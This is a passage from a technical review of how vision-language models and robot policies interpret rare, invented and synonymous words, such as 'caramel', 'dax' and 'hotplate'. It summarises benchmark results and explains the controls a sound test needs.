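A program that knew the recorded colour then gave corrections such as "Make it darker and more green." Three rounds of these reduced the average error to 22.2 units, but only 38 of the 1,000 colours ended within 5 units of the recorded colour. A separate test partly explains why. When told to make a colour "a little", "somewhat" or "much" more red, Qwen typically moved it by 1.1, 6.8 or 76.3 units. If the right colour is 24 units redder, "much more red" overshoots it by about 52 units and leaves the colour further away than before.

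The model followed the requested direction about 99% of the time, so it would have passed a test that checked only direction. The researchers measured each model's typical steps on 32 colours, then chose the phrase that came closest to the needed change. In tests with new colours, a fixed rule for choosing phrases left an average error after one correction of 12.4 units for Qwen and 11.1 for Gemma 4 12B. Choosing phrases by measured step reduced these errors to 6.9 and 5.9, mostly by avoiding large overshoots.

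*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 VLMs with people on multiple-choice questions, including some that test finding objects by colour. On questions about which colours a picture shows, people scored 92.0% and the best model, Gemini 2 Flash with written reasoning, scored 82.9%. On questions that named a colour and asked which object had it, people scored 90.1% and two versions of InternVL2.5 scored 89.6%. Those two versions scored only 71% and 72% on the first kind of question. The two sets use different pictures, so the gap is hard to interpret, but doing well at finding colours clearly doesn't guarantee doing well at naming them. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

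Two controls from the same benchmark would help in any test with scenes. The researchers turned the pictures grey and asked the same questions, because a model that answers equally well without colour must be using something else. They also recoloured pictures in nine ways and asked questions whose answers did not depend on colour. GPT-4o answered correctly on the original and all nine versions for only 46.2% of the pictures, compared with 86.2% for the best model. Swapping a blue block for a yellow one can therefore change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the word "caramel". A question such as "How many blocks are there?" can show whether this has happened.

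### Colour words in context

A chip test presents each shade alone, but people adapt colour words to what else is in view. Well before current VLMs, *Colors in Context* collected nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colours and the other has to pick it. Listeners were right 90% of the time when only one of the two alternatives was close to the target.

The paper also modelled how a listener might reason about what else the speaker could have said. In its example, "blue" fits the first and second colours, "teal" fits only the second, and "dull" fits the first and third. A listener who takes "blue" literally can only guess between the first two. But a speaker who meant the second colour could have identified it by saying "teal", and so would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the first colour has two equally ambiguous words and would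 say "blue" half the time. The odds are therefore 1/2 to 1/3 in favour of the first colour, a probability of 60%. With this reasoning, the paper's neural network chose correctly in 87.0% of the test rounds, compared with 85.1% without it and 91.1% for people.

In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to nine VLMs. The best, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, scored 87.5%, close to the 90.0% for people. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, scored 36.1%, barely above chance. In one round, the description was "orange". A second colour could also pass for orange, but people would rather call it red when it is next to the target. All four LLaVA models chose this redder colour.

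The game can easily miss a wrong meaning for "caramel", because three colours chosen at random will rarely include both a caramel and a yellow.

An object's identity can be a clue to its colour, and a plain colour chip gives no such clue. Schüz and Zarrieß (2020), in *Knowledge Supports Visual Language Grounding*, trained small networks to choose one of 11 colour words for objects in photographs. A network that used only the colours in the picture was right 45.0% of the time, and networks that were also given the object's name reached 51% to 52%. But for objects with an unusual colour, such as a red tree, adding the name lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 15.7% or 6.9%, depending on how the network combined name and colour.

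The training data contained no limes. The network that used only the picture got the colour right for 68% of limes. Adding knowledge about the object reduced this to 5%, and most of the wrong answers were "yellow", probably because vectors learned from text place "lime" near "lemon". A chip test would miss this plausible but wrong association.

Current VLMs also use different colour words for different objects. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment with computer-drawn objects in all 957 colours. InternVL3 used names with modifiers, such as "light" or "dark", in about 54% of its answers for sofas but only 6.4% for cubes. For Qwen2.5, the share of answers drawn from the 21 shared terms rose from 55% with flat samples to 90% with objects. These figures show that the vocabulary changed, but not which answers were right. Even so, someone who sells sofas should test "caramel"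 on sofas as well as on flat samples.

According to the review of earlier research in *Semantic Context Matters* (2026), the names people give colours also depend on what the colours are used for. The human participants therefore need to see the same objects as the model, or at least know what the colours are for.

### Lighting and human disagreement

Under a warm lamp, a camera may record a beige block with the same colour values as a caramel block in daylight. People partly compensate for the lamp, so if a model uses only the recorded values, its answers will differ from theirs even if its meaning for the word is right. The tester can check for this by photographing the same blocks under several lamps and seeing whether the model's answers change.

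Screens cause a similar problem in the human data. The participants in the Hues and Cues study used their own phones and computers, while the models received exact colour values. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured 16 colours on three uncalibrated screens and found no significant difference between the shifts caused by screens and those caused by ordinary changes of light. That is weak evidence that screens don't matter, because a sample of 16 colours could easily miss a small difference. A small shift could move a chip across the border between caramel and yellow, though it is unlikely to turn red into green. Differences between screens also make people seem to disagree more than they do, which lowers the standard the model has to meet. Showing everyone the chips on one calibrated screen avoids this.

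People won't agree perfectly even under ideal conditions, and Toganas and colleagues found that yellow is a particularly unsettled region. The tester can measure agreement by splitting the participants into two random groups and comparing their sets of chips. If each group calls 20 chips caramel and they share 15, precision and recall between the groups are both 0.75. The tester should then compare the model's 0.20 and 0.25 with 0.75 instead of 1.

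The standard also depends on who takes part. Most people in the Hues and Cues study chose yellow for "tractor", which the researchers trace to a popular Spanish song about a yellow tractor. A model that answered green or red would have been wrong by that group's standard, though farmers elsewhere might have agreed with it.

In the constructed case, the tester should also check what share of people accepted each of the 15 yellow chips as caramel. If the share is around 40% for most of them, the model's border for caramel differs slightly from the majority's, in a range where people also disagree. If it is below 5%, disagreement between people cannot explain the model's choices.

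## Testing with invented words

A model may pick the yellow block for "caramel" because of the training texts that contain the word, a few badly labelled pictures, or a general tendency to treat unknown words as names for familiar things. An invented word such as "dax" isolates this tendency, because the model has learned no meaning for it from training data. Carey and Bartlett used "chromium" in the same way with three-year-olds who had never heard the word.

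Tests with invented words follow two basic designs. In one, the tester shows a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one, asks for "the dax", and records which object the model chooses. In the other, the tester teaches the word by showing an object and calling it a dax, then alters the object step by step to see how much it can change before the model stops using the name.

### Invented words are not quite blank

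*Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) reviews evidence that people in different cultures, and even infants who cannot yet speak, link made-up words such as "kiki" and "bouba" to particular shapes. Most people think "kiki" is the better name for something spiky, so a test is easier for them if it gives that name to a spiky object.

Models may not use the same hints as people. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and compared the answers with those of 60 Italian speakers in an earlier study. fastText, which builds a word's vector from its short letter sequences, agreed with people's choices 66% of the time. The language models agreed 49% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is the way they split words into pieces. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and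 "etta", an Italian ending for small things, but it splits "silargloipe" into four meaningless fragments.

Careful selection reduces the chance that an invented word resembles a real one. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) generated pronounceable English-like words by computer, then dropped any that sounded like a dictionary word, shared its stem or differed from it by one letter. Checking how the model's text encoder splits each candidate also helps, because one of the pieces may be a real word.

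### Choosing an object for a new word

When children who know the word "cup" see a cup beside an unfamiliar gadget and someone asks for the "dax", they usually hand over the gadget, which is an example of mutual exclusivity.

Standard neural networks at first showed the opposite tendency. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, gave more than 400 small networks an artificial vocabulary of 100 words, each naming exactly one of 100 objects. The networks learned 90 of the pairs. Given one of the other ten words, a network that had learned this one-to-one pattern would have put all its probability on the ten unused objects. An untrained network puts about 10% there. Almost all the trained networks put less there, often close to zero, and thousands of further examples did not help. This happens because an unused object is never the right answer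 during training, so any probability it receives counts as an error, and training removes it.

*Deep daxes* (Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, 2020) showed that the result depends on how a network learns and how it chooses. The networks scored words against objects by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. Training on the word "book" and a picture of a book could push the word away from other objects, the picture away from other words, or both.

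They also compared two choice rules. The simple rule picks the object most similar to the word. The other rule takes into account the other words a speaker could have used, and picks the object for which the word has the largest share of the total similarity across all words. Suppose "dax" has a similarity of 0.3 with both a cup and a gadget, so the simple rule produces a tie. "Cup" has a similarity of 0.9 with the cup and 0.1 with the gadget. If these are the only two words, "dax" has 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of the cup's total and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of the gadget's, so this rule picks the gadget.

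The table gives the share of trials in which the networks chose the unfamiliar object. One dataset represented objects as plain symbols, and the other used photographs, with dogs as the unfamiliar objects.

| What competes in training | Symbols, simple rule | Symbols, speaker rule | Photos, simple rule | Photos, speaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
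| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Chance | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

With symbols, networks trained in the same way scored 37% or 80% depending only on the choice rule. A tester should therefore use the same rule as the finished product. An image search that ranks pictures for a query follows the simple rule, while a program that picks the best label for each object is closer to the speaker rule. The words and objects were not completely new, because Gulordava and colleagues let them appear in training as wrong answers. Without this, the vectors for those words and objects would have stayed random.

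Speech models avoid that difficulty because even an unknown word consists of familiar sounds. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match spoken words to pictures of 13 kinds of things, such as clocks and elephants. They then tested it on 20 other kinds, including guitars, using real words kept out of the training rather than invented ones. Given an unfamiliar word and pictures of one familiar and one unfamiliar thing, four versions of the model chose the unfamiliar thing 56% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

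An effect this small needs controls, and the study has three. When both pictures showed unfamiliar things, the model was right about half the time, so it had not already learned the words. When the word did not match the unfamiliar picture, as with "ball" and a guitar, the model still chose that picture in 53% to 59% of trials. When the word was familiar, it chose the familiar thing 70% to 87% of the time, so it was not simply choosing whatever was unfamiliar.

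Nortje and colleagues attribute the bias to how the vectors are arranged. Training pushes the familiar kinds apart, and unfamiliar words and pictures end up together in the space between them. But some words differ greatly from the average. When the model heard "bus", it picked a boat over a bus in 91% of trials, probably because the two words begin alike. A test using only "bus" would have shown a strong bias in the opposite direction.

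A year later, *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneață, Nortje and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger bias, 66% to 68%, in a better model that almost never confused the familiar things.

### Vision-language models in cluttered rooms

*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to VLMs and more realistic scenes. The researchers rendered living rooms and bedrooms containing everyday toys and one of 64 computer-designed objects that resemble nothing in particular. The models had to draw a box or an outline around "the dax". Each condition had 100 scenes, seen from 25 viewpoints, and the researchers ran every model three times with new pairings of words and objects.

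Their score counts only cases in which the model also recognised the familiar objects. If a is the rate at which it assigns the new word to the unfamiliar object, and b the rate at which it assigns the word to a familiar one, then

score = (a − b) / (a + b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of these choices that went to the unfamiliar object.

| Model | Score, one familiar object | Share | Score, two familiar objects | Share |
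|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.472 | 74% | 0.050 | 53% |
| F-LMM | 0.263 | 63% | −0.286 | 36% |
| LISA | 0.025 | 51% | −0.421 | 29% |
| Sa2VA | −0.035 | 48% | −0.477 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | −0.063 | 47% | −0.419 | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.112 | 44% | −0.682 | 16% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | −0.333 | 33% |

Adding a second familiar object to the scene lowered the average score by 0.46, which Thai and colleagues interpret as a sharp fall in performance when a scene becomes slightly more complex. Most of the drop comes from the scoring, though. The score of a model that picks objects at random would drop by 0.33, because there are now two wrong objects and one right one. Compared with chance, CogVLM had a clear bias toward the unfamiliar object in both kinds of scene, F-LMM had this bias only in the simpler scenes, and OMG-LLaVA leaned toward familiar objects.

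Gemini's figures are based on few answers because it drew no box for the new word in nearly 90% of cases. The researchers suggest that its developers trained it to avoid making things up. CogVLM always drew a box. Drawing no box is arguably better when a user types a meaningless word into a detector, but it counts as a failure when the task is to guess what a new word means.

Every model also scored higher when the prompt listed what was in the room, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". When a room held two unfamiliar objects, describing where things stood raised Gemini's rate of correct choices from about 2% to 29%, and CogVLM's from 37% to 49%. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

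### Extending a newly taught word

The most detailed study of the teaching design, by Tür and colleagues in June 2026, found that models accept a new name for too wide a range of objects. The study used 30 familiar objects, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 objects that resemble nothing real. The researchers altered each object in 11 ways, such as changing its colour or removing parts, in up to 20 steps each, and produced 19,176 images. They tested Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

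In one task, the models saw five captioned pictures, one of which showed an object with its invented name, and then had to complete the caption for an altered version of that object. All five models used the new name least for familiar objects. When a chair was captioned "blomwich", for example, the models often still called it a chair, and GPT-4o mini had an especially strong preference for the old names. The models used the new names most for wholly unfamiliar objects. This resembles mutual exclusivity, except that the caption had explicitly stated what the new word meant.

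Another task showed only the original and the altered object and asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether both could have the new name. Thirty people answered the same question for 800 pairs, with three ratings per pair. People and models largely agreed on which changes matter most (rank correlations ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini), but most models accepted larger changes. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated unfamiliar objects two points lower than familiar ones, but the models rated the two almost the same.

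People and models gave similar ratings for changes of colour and texture. That fits names for objects, since an object usually keeps its name when its colour changes. To test an invented colour word, a tester has to instead keep the colour and change the shape, then keep the shape and shift the colour toward similar colours.

Some of the excess acceptance may come from a tendency to agree rather than from word meanings that are too wide. The researchers showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked the same question. Its most common answer was 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, "agree". The study reports this check for only this one of the five models, so it is unclear how much of the others' acceptance has the same cause.

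Some of the pictures were also flawed. Of 100 altered pairs the researchers inspected, 18 had a faulty or unintended change. People and models saw the same pictures, so these flaws are unlikely to explain the gap between them, but they make the exact step at which a name fails less certain. The two tasks can also give different results for the same model. Across conditions, the correlation between results on the two tasks was 0.86 for Gemini but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini.

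### Learning from ambiguous scenes

Outside the laboratory, people rarely teach a word by pointing at a single object and naming it. Two benchmarks from 2023 tested whether models could work out what a new word meant from scenes where it could mean several things.

*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains nine kinds of problems built from simple computer-drawn objects. Each problem shows six pictures captioned with invented words, then a seventh picture with five possible captions. The words change meaning from one problem to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. When the words named colours, people chose the correct caption 87% of the time. The best model that worked from the pictures, a small version of Flamingo, scored 35%, compared with 20% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 scored 82%, but it received accurate written descriptions instead of pictures, so it only had to match invented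 words to English ones, such as "dax" to "green".

The colour problems can't rule out that shortcut. The scenes use eight distinct colours, including brown and yellow but nothing in between, so a model could get full marks by translating every new word into the nearest colour word it knows. The same shortcut would lead it to treat "caramel" as yellow.

In *World-to-Words*, Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) trained a model called OctoBERT on captioned photographs after removing all examples containing any of 31 chosen words. They call these words unseen because the model was never trained on them together with a picture, although its text encoder may already have learned them. The test replaced one word of a caption with a blank, and the model had to supply the word and locate the object in the picture. For unseen words, it supplied the right word only 4% of the time but located the object 61% of the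 time, close to the 67% for familiar words. When the caption described men sitting on an elephant in a village, with "elephant" left blank, the model located the elephant but suggested the word "animal".

After eight captioned examples per word, with no boxes to show which object was meant, OctoBERT did far better at supplying the missing words. The 61% matters more to a tester, though, because the model found most of the objects without being given the word. The rest of the sentence and the picture left few candidates. A model that finds "the dax" from a detailed sentence may therefore not have learned what "dax" means.

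### Controls that a sound test needs

A test can rule out such explanations by changing one thing at a time. In the invented results below, a cup and a gadget are on the table, and each figure is the share of trials in which the model picks the gadget.

| Request | Mutual exclusivity | Preference for odd objects | New words go to familiar things |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the dax" | 85% | 85% | 15% |
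| "Pick an object" | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| "Pick the cup" | 2% | 30% | 2% |

Adding the request without a word to "Pick the dax" makes it possible to distinguish the first two models. The request for the cup confirms that the model knows the familiar name.

A test of mutual exclusivity needs a familiar thing for the model to rule out. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 45 small text-only models on sentences that introduced a familiar thing and an invented one. In the full test, the models favoured an invented word over the familiar noun in 2.7 of 8 items, fewer than the 4 expected by chance. When the sentences left out the familiar thing, the figure rose to 6.0, even though there was no longer anything to exclude. Reading one invented word had made the models more likely to produce another. The shorter version alone would therefore have led researchers to conclude, wrongly,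 that these models show mutual exclusivity.

Swapping roles controls for a model's preference for a particular object or word. The tester can show the model two gadgets, teach it that one is called a dax, and ask for the dax. In half of the trials, the tester gives the name to the other gadget. A model that picks the same gadget every time is responding to its appearance, not its name. The tester should also swap the gadgets' positions and the invented words. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a test for language models, swaps its invented words throughout so that a preference for one of them lowers the score.

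The test should also let the model answer "none of these" and include some scenes where that is the right answer, such as a table with only a cup and a ball. Otherwise every unknown word will appear to have a meaning, just as training without a "nothing" outcome forces every word onto some object. The tester should report "none of these" answers separately from wrong choices. Most scenes should still contain a suitable object, because a model that always answered "none of these" would never choose a wrong object.

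Finally, detecting small effects takes many trials. If a model picks the unfamiliar object in 12 of 20 trials (60%), random guessing would do at least as well a quarter of the time. For 60 out of 100, the chance is about 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, a tester needs about 200 trials, spread over many words and scenes, because 200 trials with "bus" would mostly measure how the model handles that one word. Single answers can be close to noise. In one condition of the Italian study by Chen and colleagues, the model o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs for only 16% of the questions, while random guessing between two options would produce 25%.

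### From invented words to rare ones

Even a well-controlled result with an invented word like "dax" may not carry over to a real word like "caramel". Suppose a table holds a yellow block, a blue block and a caramel-coloured block, and the model has no name for the last colour. When someone asks for the dax block, mutual exclusivity leads the model to choose the caramel-coloured one. But "caramel" appeared many times in the model's training text, and the vector learned for it may lie closest to the yellow block. That association can override mutual exclusivity, so that the model chooses the yellow block when asked for the caramel one.

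Trouble with invented words also does not prove trouble with rare ones. GR00T N1.7 followed real synonyms that were missing from its robot instructions, but not made-up words. Tür and colleagues taught their names within the prompt, whereas a model forms its meaning for "caramel" during training, and the two processes may not produce the same mistakes.

Mutual exclusivity is not always the right habit either. It is a bias against synonyms, as Gulordava and colleagues point out, and many rare words are synonyms or more specific names for familiar things. Gandhi and Lake give the example of a Dalmatian, which is also a dog and a mammal. If a customer asks for a "settee" and the picture shows a sofa and an odd-looking lamp, a model that reserves new words for things it can't yet name will pick the lamp. In a shop where 70% of the unfamiliar words are other names for familiar goods, a model that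 always followed this bias would be wrong on at least 70% of those words.

Experience makes the bias less useful. Gandhi and Lake went through three translation datasets sentence by sentence and checked how often a new word in one language came with a new word in the other. The rate started above 90% but fell below that within 300 to 4,000 sentences. A model trained on much of the web already has names for most things, so a rare word is more likely to be another name for one of them. Learning two names for everything also seems to weaken the bias. In most of the comparisons by Oneață and colleagues, models trained on two languages had a weaker bias than models trained on one. For example, adding Dutch to an English model lowered the bias from 66.2% to 63.5%, though adding it to a French model raised the bias from 67.6% to 69.4%.

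Invented words are most useful as a baseline for real ones. The tester runs the same scenes with the invented word "dax", the real word "caramel", and a synonym such as "settee", for which the right answer is a familiar object. If the model picks the yellow block in 35% of trials with "dax" and 80% with "caramel", the extra 45 points come from something it has learned about "caramel". If the figures are about equal, the model probably has no particular meaning for "caramel" and is treating it like any other unknown word.

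## Testing a robot that acts on the word

Tests of robots usually report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task. Suppose a robot told to pick up the caramel block succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes. In the other 40, it may have gone to the yellow block, or it may have gone to the caramel block and dropped it. The successes are ambiguous too, because a robot that ignores the instruction and always takes the nearer of two blocks would succeed about 50 times.

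To separate these cases, a tester has to record which object the robot goes to as well as whether it finishes the task, then repeat the same scene with a different word.

### The early hope for synonyms

Language models place words with similar meanings close together, so a robot that has learned "flag" might also follow "banner" without further training. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues tested this in a simulated room. They trained agents by trial and error to choose between two objects in response to commands such as "Find a flag", then replaced the noun with a synonym.

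An agent with word vectors from BERT found and lifted the right object in 77% of the synonym episodes, compared with 93% of the episodes that used the training words. A similar agent with random word vectors scored 49%, no better than the 50% expected from picking one of the two objects at random. The BERT agent therefore kept 27 of its 43 points above chance, or about 63%, when synonyms replaced the training words.

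In a harder task, the agent had to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray. The most robust agent, which had also trained with occasional typing errors, succeeded 88% of the time when the instruction used a synonym for the object, 79% with a synonym for the bed or tray, and 70% with both. It also succeeded on 70% of instructions that people had typed freely. People following such instructions succeeded 69% of the time, so many of the agent's failures probably came from unclear requests.

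In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on recordings of people operating it. They tested it on about 15,000 instructions worded differently from those in training. The arm completed 60.2% of the tasks with a pretrained text encoder and 37.6% without one. In 16 languages that shared no vocabulary with the training instructions, the figures were 56.0% and 27.9%.

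A robot's success rate can overstate how well it understands instructions. Without the pretrained encoder, the policy had no way to learn what a French or Spanish instruction meant, yet it completed 27.9% of the tasks. Random movements completed none, so the policy was presumably repeating practised movements that happened to suit the scene. The 56.0% success rate is therefore better compared with 27.9% than with zero. Lynch and Sermanet also stress that they tested new ways of asking for a fixed set of behaviours, not new behaviours.

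### Scoring the choice apart from the movement

In *From Intention to Execution* (June 2025), Fang, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object in each episode, whether it grasped the object and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives averages over 50 simulated tasks based on the BridgeV2 robot dataset.

| Policy | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
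|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on BridgeV2 only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, with earlier robot training | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

For the first four policies, most failures happened after the gripper had come close to the right object. However, the simplest scenes contained only the object to move and its destination, so a practised movement could lead to the right object without any instruction. The high scores in the first column are therefore not all due to the words. When the researchers added other objects and replaced the object's name with an indirect description, the same four policies came close to the right object in only 39% to 56% of episodes.

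In two case studies, Fang and colleagues also counted wrong-object attempts, episodes in which the robot moved any object other than the one requested. Describing a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable caused almost no such attempts, and adding extra objects to the table also caused almost none. Wrong-object attempts rose sharply when the request used that description and a toy rabbit was on the table. All the policies made many wrong-object attempts when asked for orange juice with an orange nearby.

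The robot seems to take "orange juice" to mean the fruit, a plausible but wrong meaning, but it might go to the orange whatever the instruction, or bump into it on the way to the carton, which also counts as an attempt. To check, a tester could ask for "the carton" in the same scene, then replace the orange with an apple, and count only grasps. If the robot grasps the orange only when the instruction contains the word "orange", the word is causing the error.

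A robot can follow the noun in an instruction but not the verb. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies on a real robot arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm. They then told the robot to rotate the banana. Two of the three policies, π0.5 and OTTER, usually went to the banana but moved it back, as they had in training. The researchers scored the choice of object, the movement and the completed task separately, so the results showed that these policies had chosen the right object but made the wrong movement.

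### Synonyms that lead to the right bowl

Kurihara and Sunamoto's November 2026 study of GR00T N1.7 separates choice from completion most carefully. They used LIBERO, a popular set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks that normally tests a policy on the same instructions it was trained with. In one scene, there is a black bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. One task is to put the bowl from the stove on a plate, and the other is to do the same with the bowl from the cabinet, so the two instructions differ only in the landmark word.

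The researchers replaced "stove" with five synonyms, including "hob" and "hotplate", and "wooden cabinet" with five others, including "sideboard" and "bureau". None of these had appeared in the training instructions. The researchers counted a bowl as chosen if the gripper came within 10 cm of it. Each cell of the table gives the number for the stove task, then the number for the cabinet task.

| Landmark word in the instruction | Episodes per task | Chose the task's own bowl | Chose the other bowl | Completed the task |
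|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 50 |
| Its synonyms | 250 | 237 / 223 | 3 / 0 | 225 / 169 |
| Invented words | 150 | 0 / 4 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| The other landmark's word | 50 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
| A synonym of the other landmark | 50 | 0 / 0 | 41 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
| No landmark | 50 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

The synonyms worked because of their meaning. Invented words in their place almost never led the robot to the right bowl, and "hob" in the cabinet task sent it to the bowl on the stove every time.

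Even so, the robot completed the cabinet task with synonyms only 67.6% of the time, as mentioned earlier. In 54 of the 81 failures it had already reached the right bowl, and in the other 27 it reached neither bowl, so it never went to the wrong one. The success rate alone would have made it look as if the robot misunderstood "sideboard" or "bureau" about a third of the time. In the stove task, the overall drop from 98% to 90% was too small to be conclusive, but for "hotplate" alone, successes fell to 31 of 50.

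The results for choice depend partly on the 10 cm limit. With invented words, the gripper came within 15 cm of the cabinet's bowl in about half the episodes of both tasks. A 15 cm limit would have raised the invented words' right choices in the cabinet task from 4 to 68, while a 6 cm limit would have lowered the synonyms' right choices from 223 to 156. A tester should therefore report results at several limits and apply the same limits to the invented words.

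A third task asks for the bowl next to the ramekin. The robot completed 12.8% of the episodes with synonyms of "ramekin" and 70.9% with invented words. The synonyms disrupted its movement more than nonsense did, but the task can't show whether the robot understood them. With synonyms, the gripper still came within 10 cm of the right bowl in 225 of 250 episodes and never went to the other bowl, so the failures don't show that the robot gave the synonyms wrong meanings. The gripper also came that close in 36 of 51 episodes when the instruction named no landmark, so the scene was already leading it toward that bowl.

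### Swapping a word inside the policy

Kurihara and Sunamoto changed the landmark word inside the policy, GR00T N1.7, to find out what the word does. The policy begins with a VLM, which turns each piece of the instruction and the images into a vector. A small network called the connector then mixes these vectors, so information from one word can spread to the others and to the image. An action generator turns the result into movements.

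The researchers gave the robot the original instruction but replaced the landmark word's vectors with those of the other landmark. When they made this swap before the connector, the robot went to the other bowl in all 50 episodes of each task. When they made it after the connector, the robot changed its choice in 0 of 50 episodes of one task and 1 of 50 of the other, because the information had spread to other vectors by then. To redirect the robot at that stage, they had to swap at least two of three groups of vectors: the landmark word, the rest of the instruction and the image.

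They then tried the swap on the five synonyms with the lowest completion rates. Restoring the original word's vectors before the connector raised completion from 158 to 244 of 250 episodes. In the ramekin task, completion rose from 29 of 254 to 251 of 251, so the arm was evidently capable of the movement. A control swap of the same number of other vectors made no clear difference. The synonym's vector is probably similar enough to the original for the robot to select the right bowl, but not similar enough for it to produce the practised movement reliably. The researchers also suspect the vector, but fixing the failure at that point doesn't prove that it begins there.

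One control shows how a test inside a policy can mislead. The robot never completed the stove task when the instruction lacked the landmark, but it completed the task in 45 of 50 episodes when every word of the instruction was hidden from the action generator after the connector. The connector had probably already passed the necessary information to the image vectors. The second result alone could therefore be mistaken for proof that the robot ignored the words.

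### Training with varied landmark words

Kurihara and Sunamoto also tried to correct the robot's movement by training the policy further on the same demonstrations with more varied instructions. For the cabinet task, the instruction used either "wooden cabinet" or "chest of drawers", chosen at random. They did the same with "stove" and "hotplate", and used four names for the ramekin.

Training with one additional name for the cabinet was enough to fix the robot's handling of four other synonyms that were still absent from training. Across three training runs, its completion rate on the cabinet task with those four synonyms rose to between 98.5% and 100%. The rate was 61.5% to 65.0% after the same amount of training on the original instructions, and 64.7% to 69.5% when the verbs varied instead. Training only the connector worked about as well, although changes elsewhere in the action-generating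 part could also produce much of the improvement.

As a side effect, the repair gave the policy a default bowl, which happened to be the right one in the cabinet task. With an invented word in that task, the repaired policy went to the cabinet's bowl in 24 to 28 of 50 episodes, compared with 0 to 3 after training on the original instructions. The default does not explain the whole gain, because the repaired policy completed only 10 to 15 of 50 episodes with invented words. But the study could not show that the repair also works when the other bowl is the right one, since the stove synonyms left almost no room for improvement. These results come from one policy and a few tasks with English words.

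Fang and colleagues also trained π0 on rephrased instructions. Afterwards, unfamiliar verbs no longer reduced how often it approached the right object, but its success rate still fell from 70.5% to 41.3% when a description such as "purple object" replaced an object's name. Rephrased training instructions apparently have to include the kind of wording the model fails on.

### When the scene or a remembered place decides

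A policy can use one part of an instruction and ignore another. GR00T N1.7 followed the landmark words, but when Kurihara and Sunamoto named a destination other than the plate, it still put the bowl on the plate in 196 of 200 episodes. The destination had always been the plate in that policy's LIBERO training, so the destination phrase had never changed the correct action.

In some scenes, a robot can complete the task without the instruction. In five of the ten tasks in that part of LIBERO, leaving the landmark out of the instruction changed the completion rate by no more than two percentage points, so those tasks cannot test whether the robot understands the landmark word.

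*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) describes a policy trained to put salad dressing in a basket. The policy made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters. It also reached for alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place, and grasped at empty air when the researchers removed the bottle. The researchers reported these behaviors without counting how often they occurred.

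The same paper reports that success fell from over 90% to 0.0% on its altered tasks. The drop came mainly from moving objects or changing the task, so it does not measure language understanding. Policies often coped with paraphrased instructions, but this is no evidence that a policy understands the paraphrase if it also acts normally when given random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly found that the policies it tested were largely insensitive to rewording and tended to ignore the instructions completely.

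Asking for a different object in the same scene is a better test. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation and on real robots in *Encoded but Not in Control*, and all their policies mostly picked up the scene's original target. The instruction affected the policies' internal predictions, but too weakly to control the action. Results can differ even between versions of one policy. Kurihara and Sunamoto cite that study as finding that a GR00T N1.7 trained on all of LIBERO still completed the original task 90.9% of the time. Their own GR00T N1.7, trained only on LIBERO's object tasks, did so in 1 of 500 episodes. The two tests also used different starting positions, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

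A policy that responds to an object's name may still have linked that name to the wrong thing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects to new places and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always went to the place where the requested object had stood in training, even though another object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

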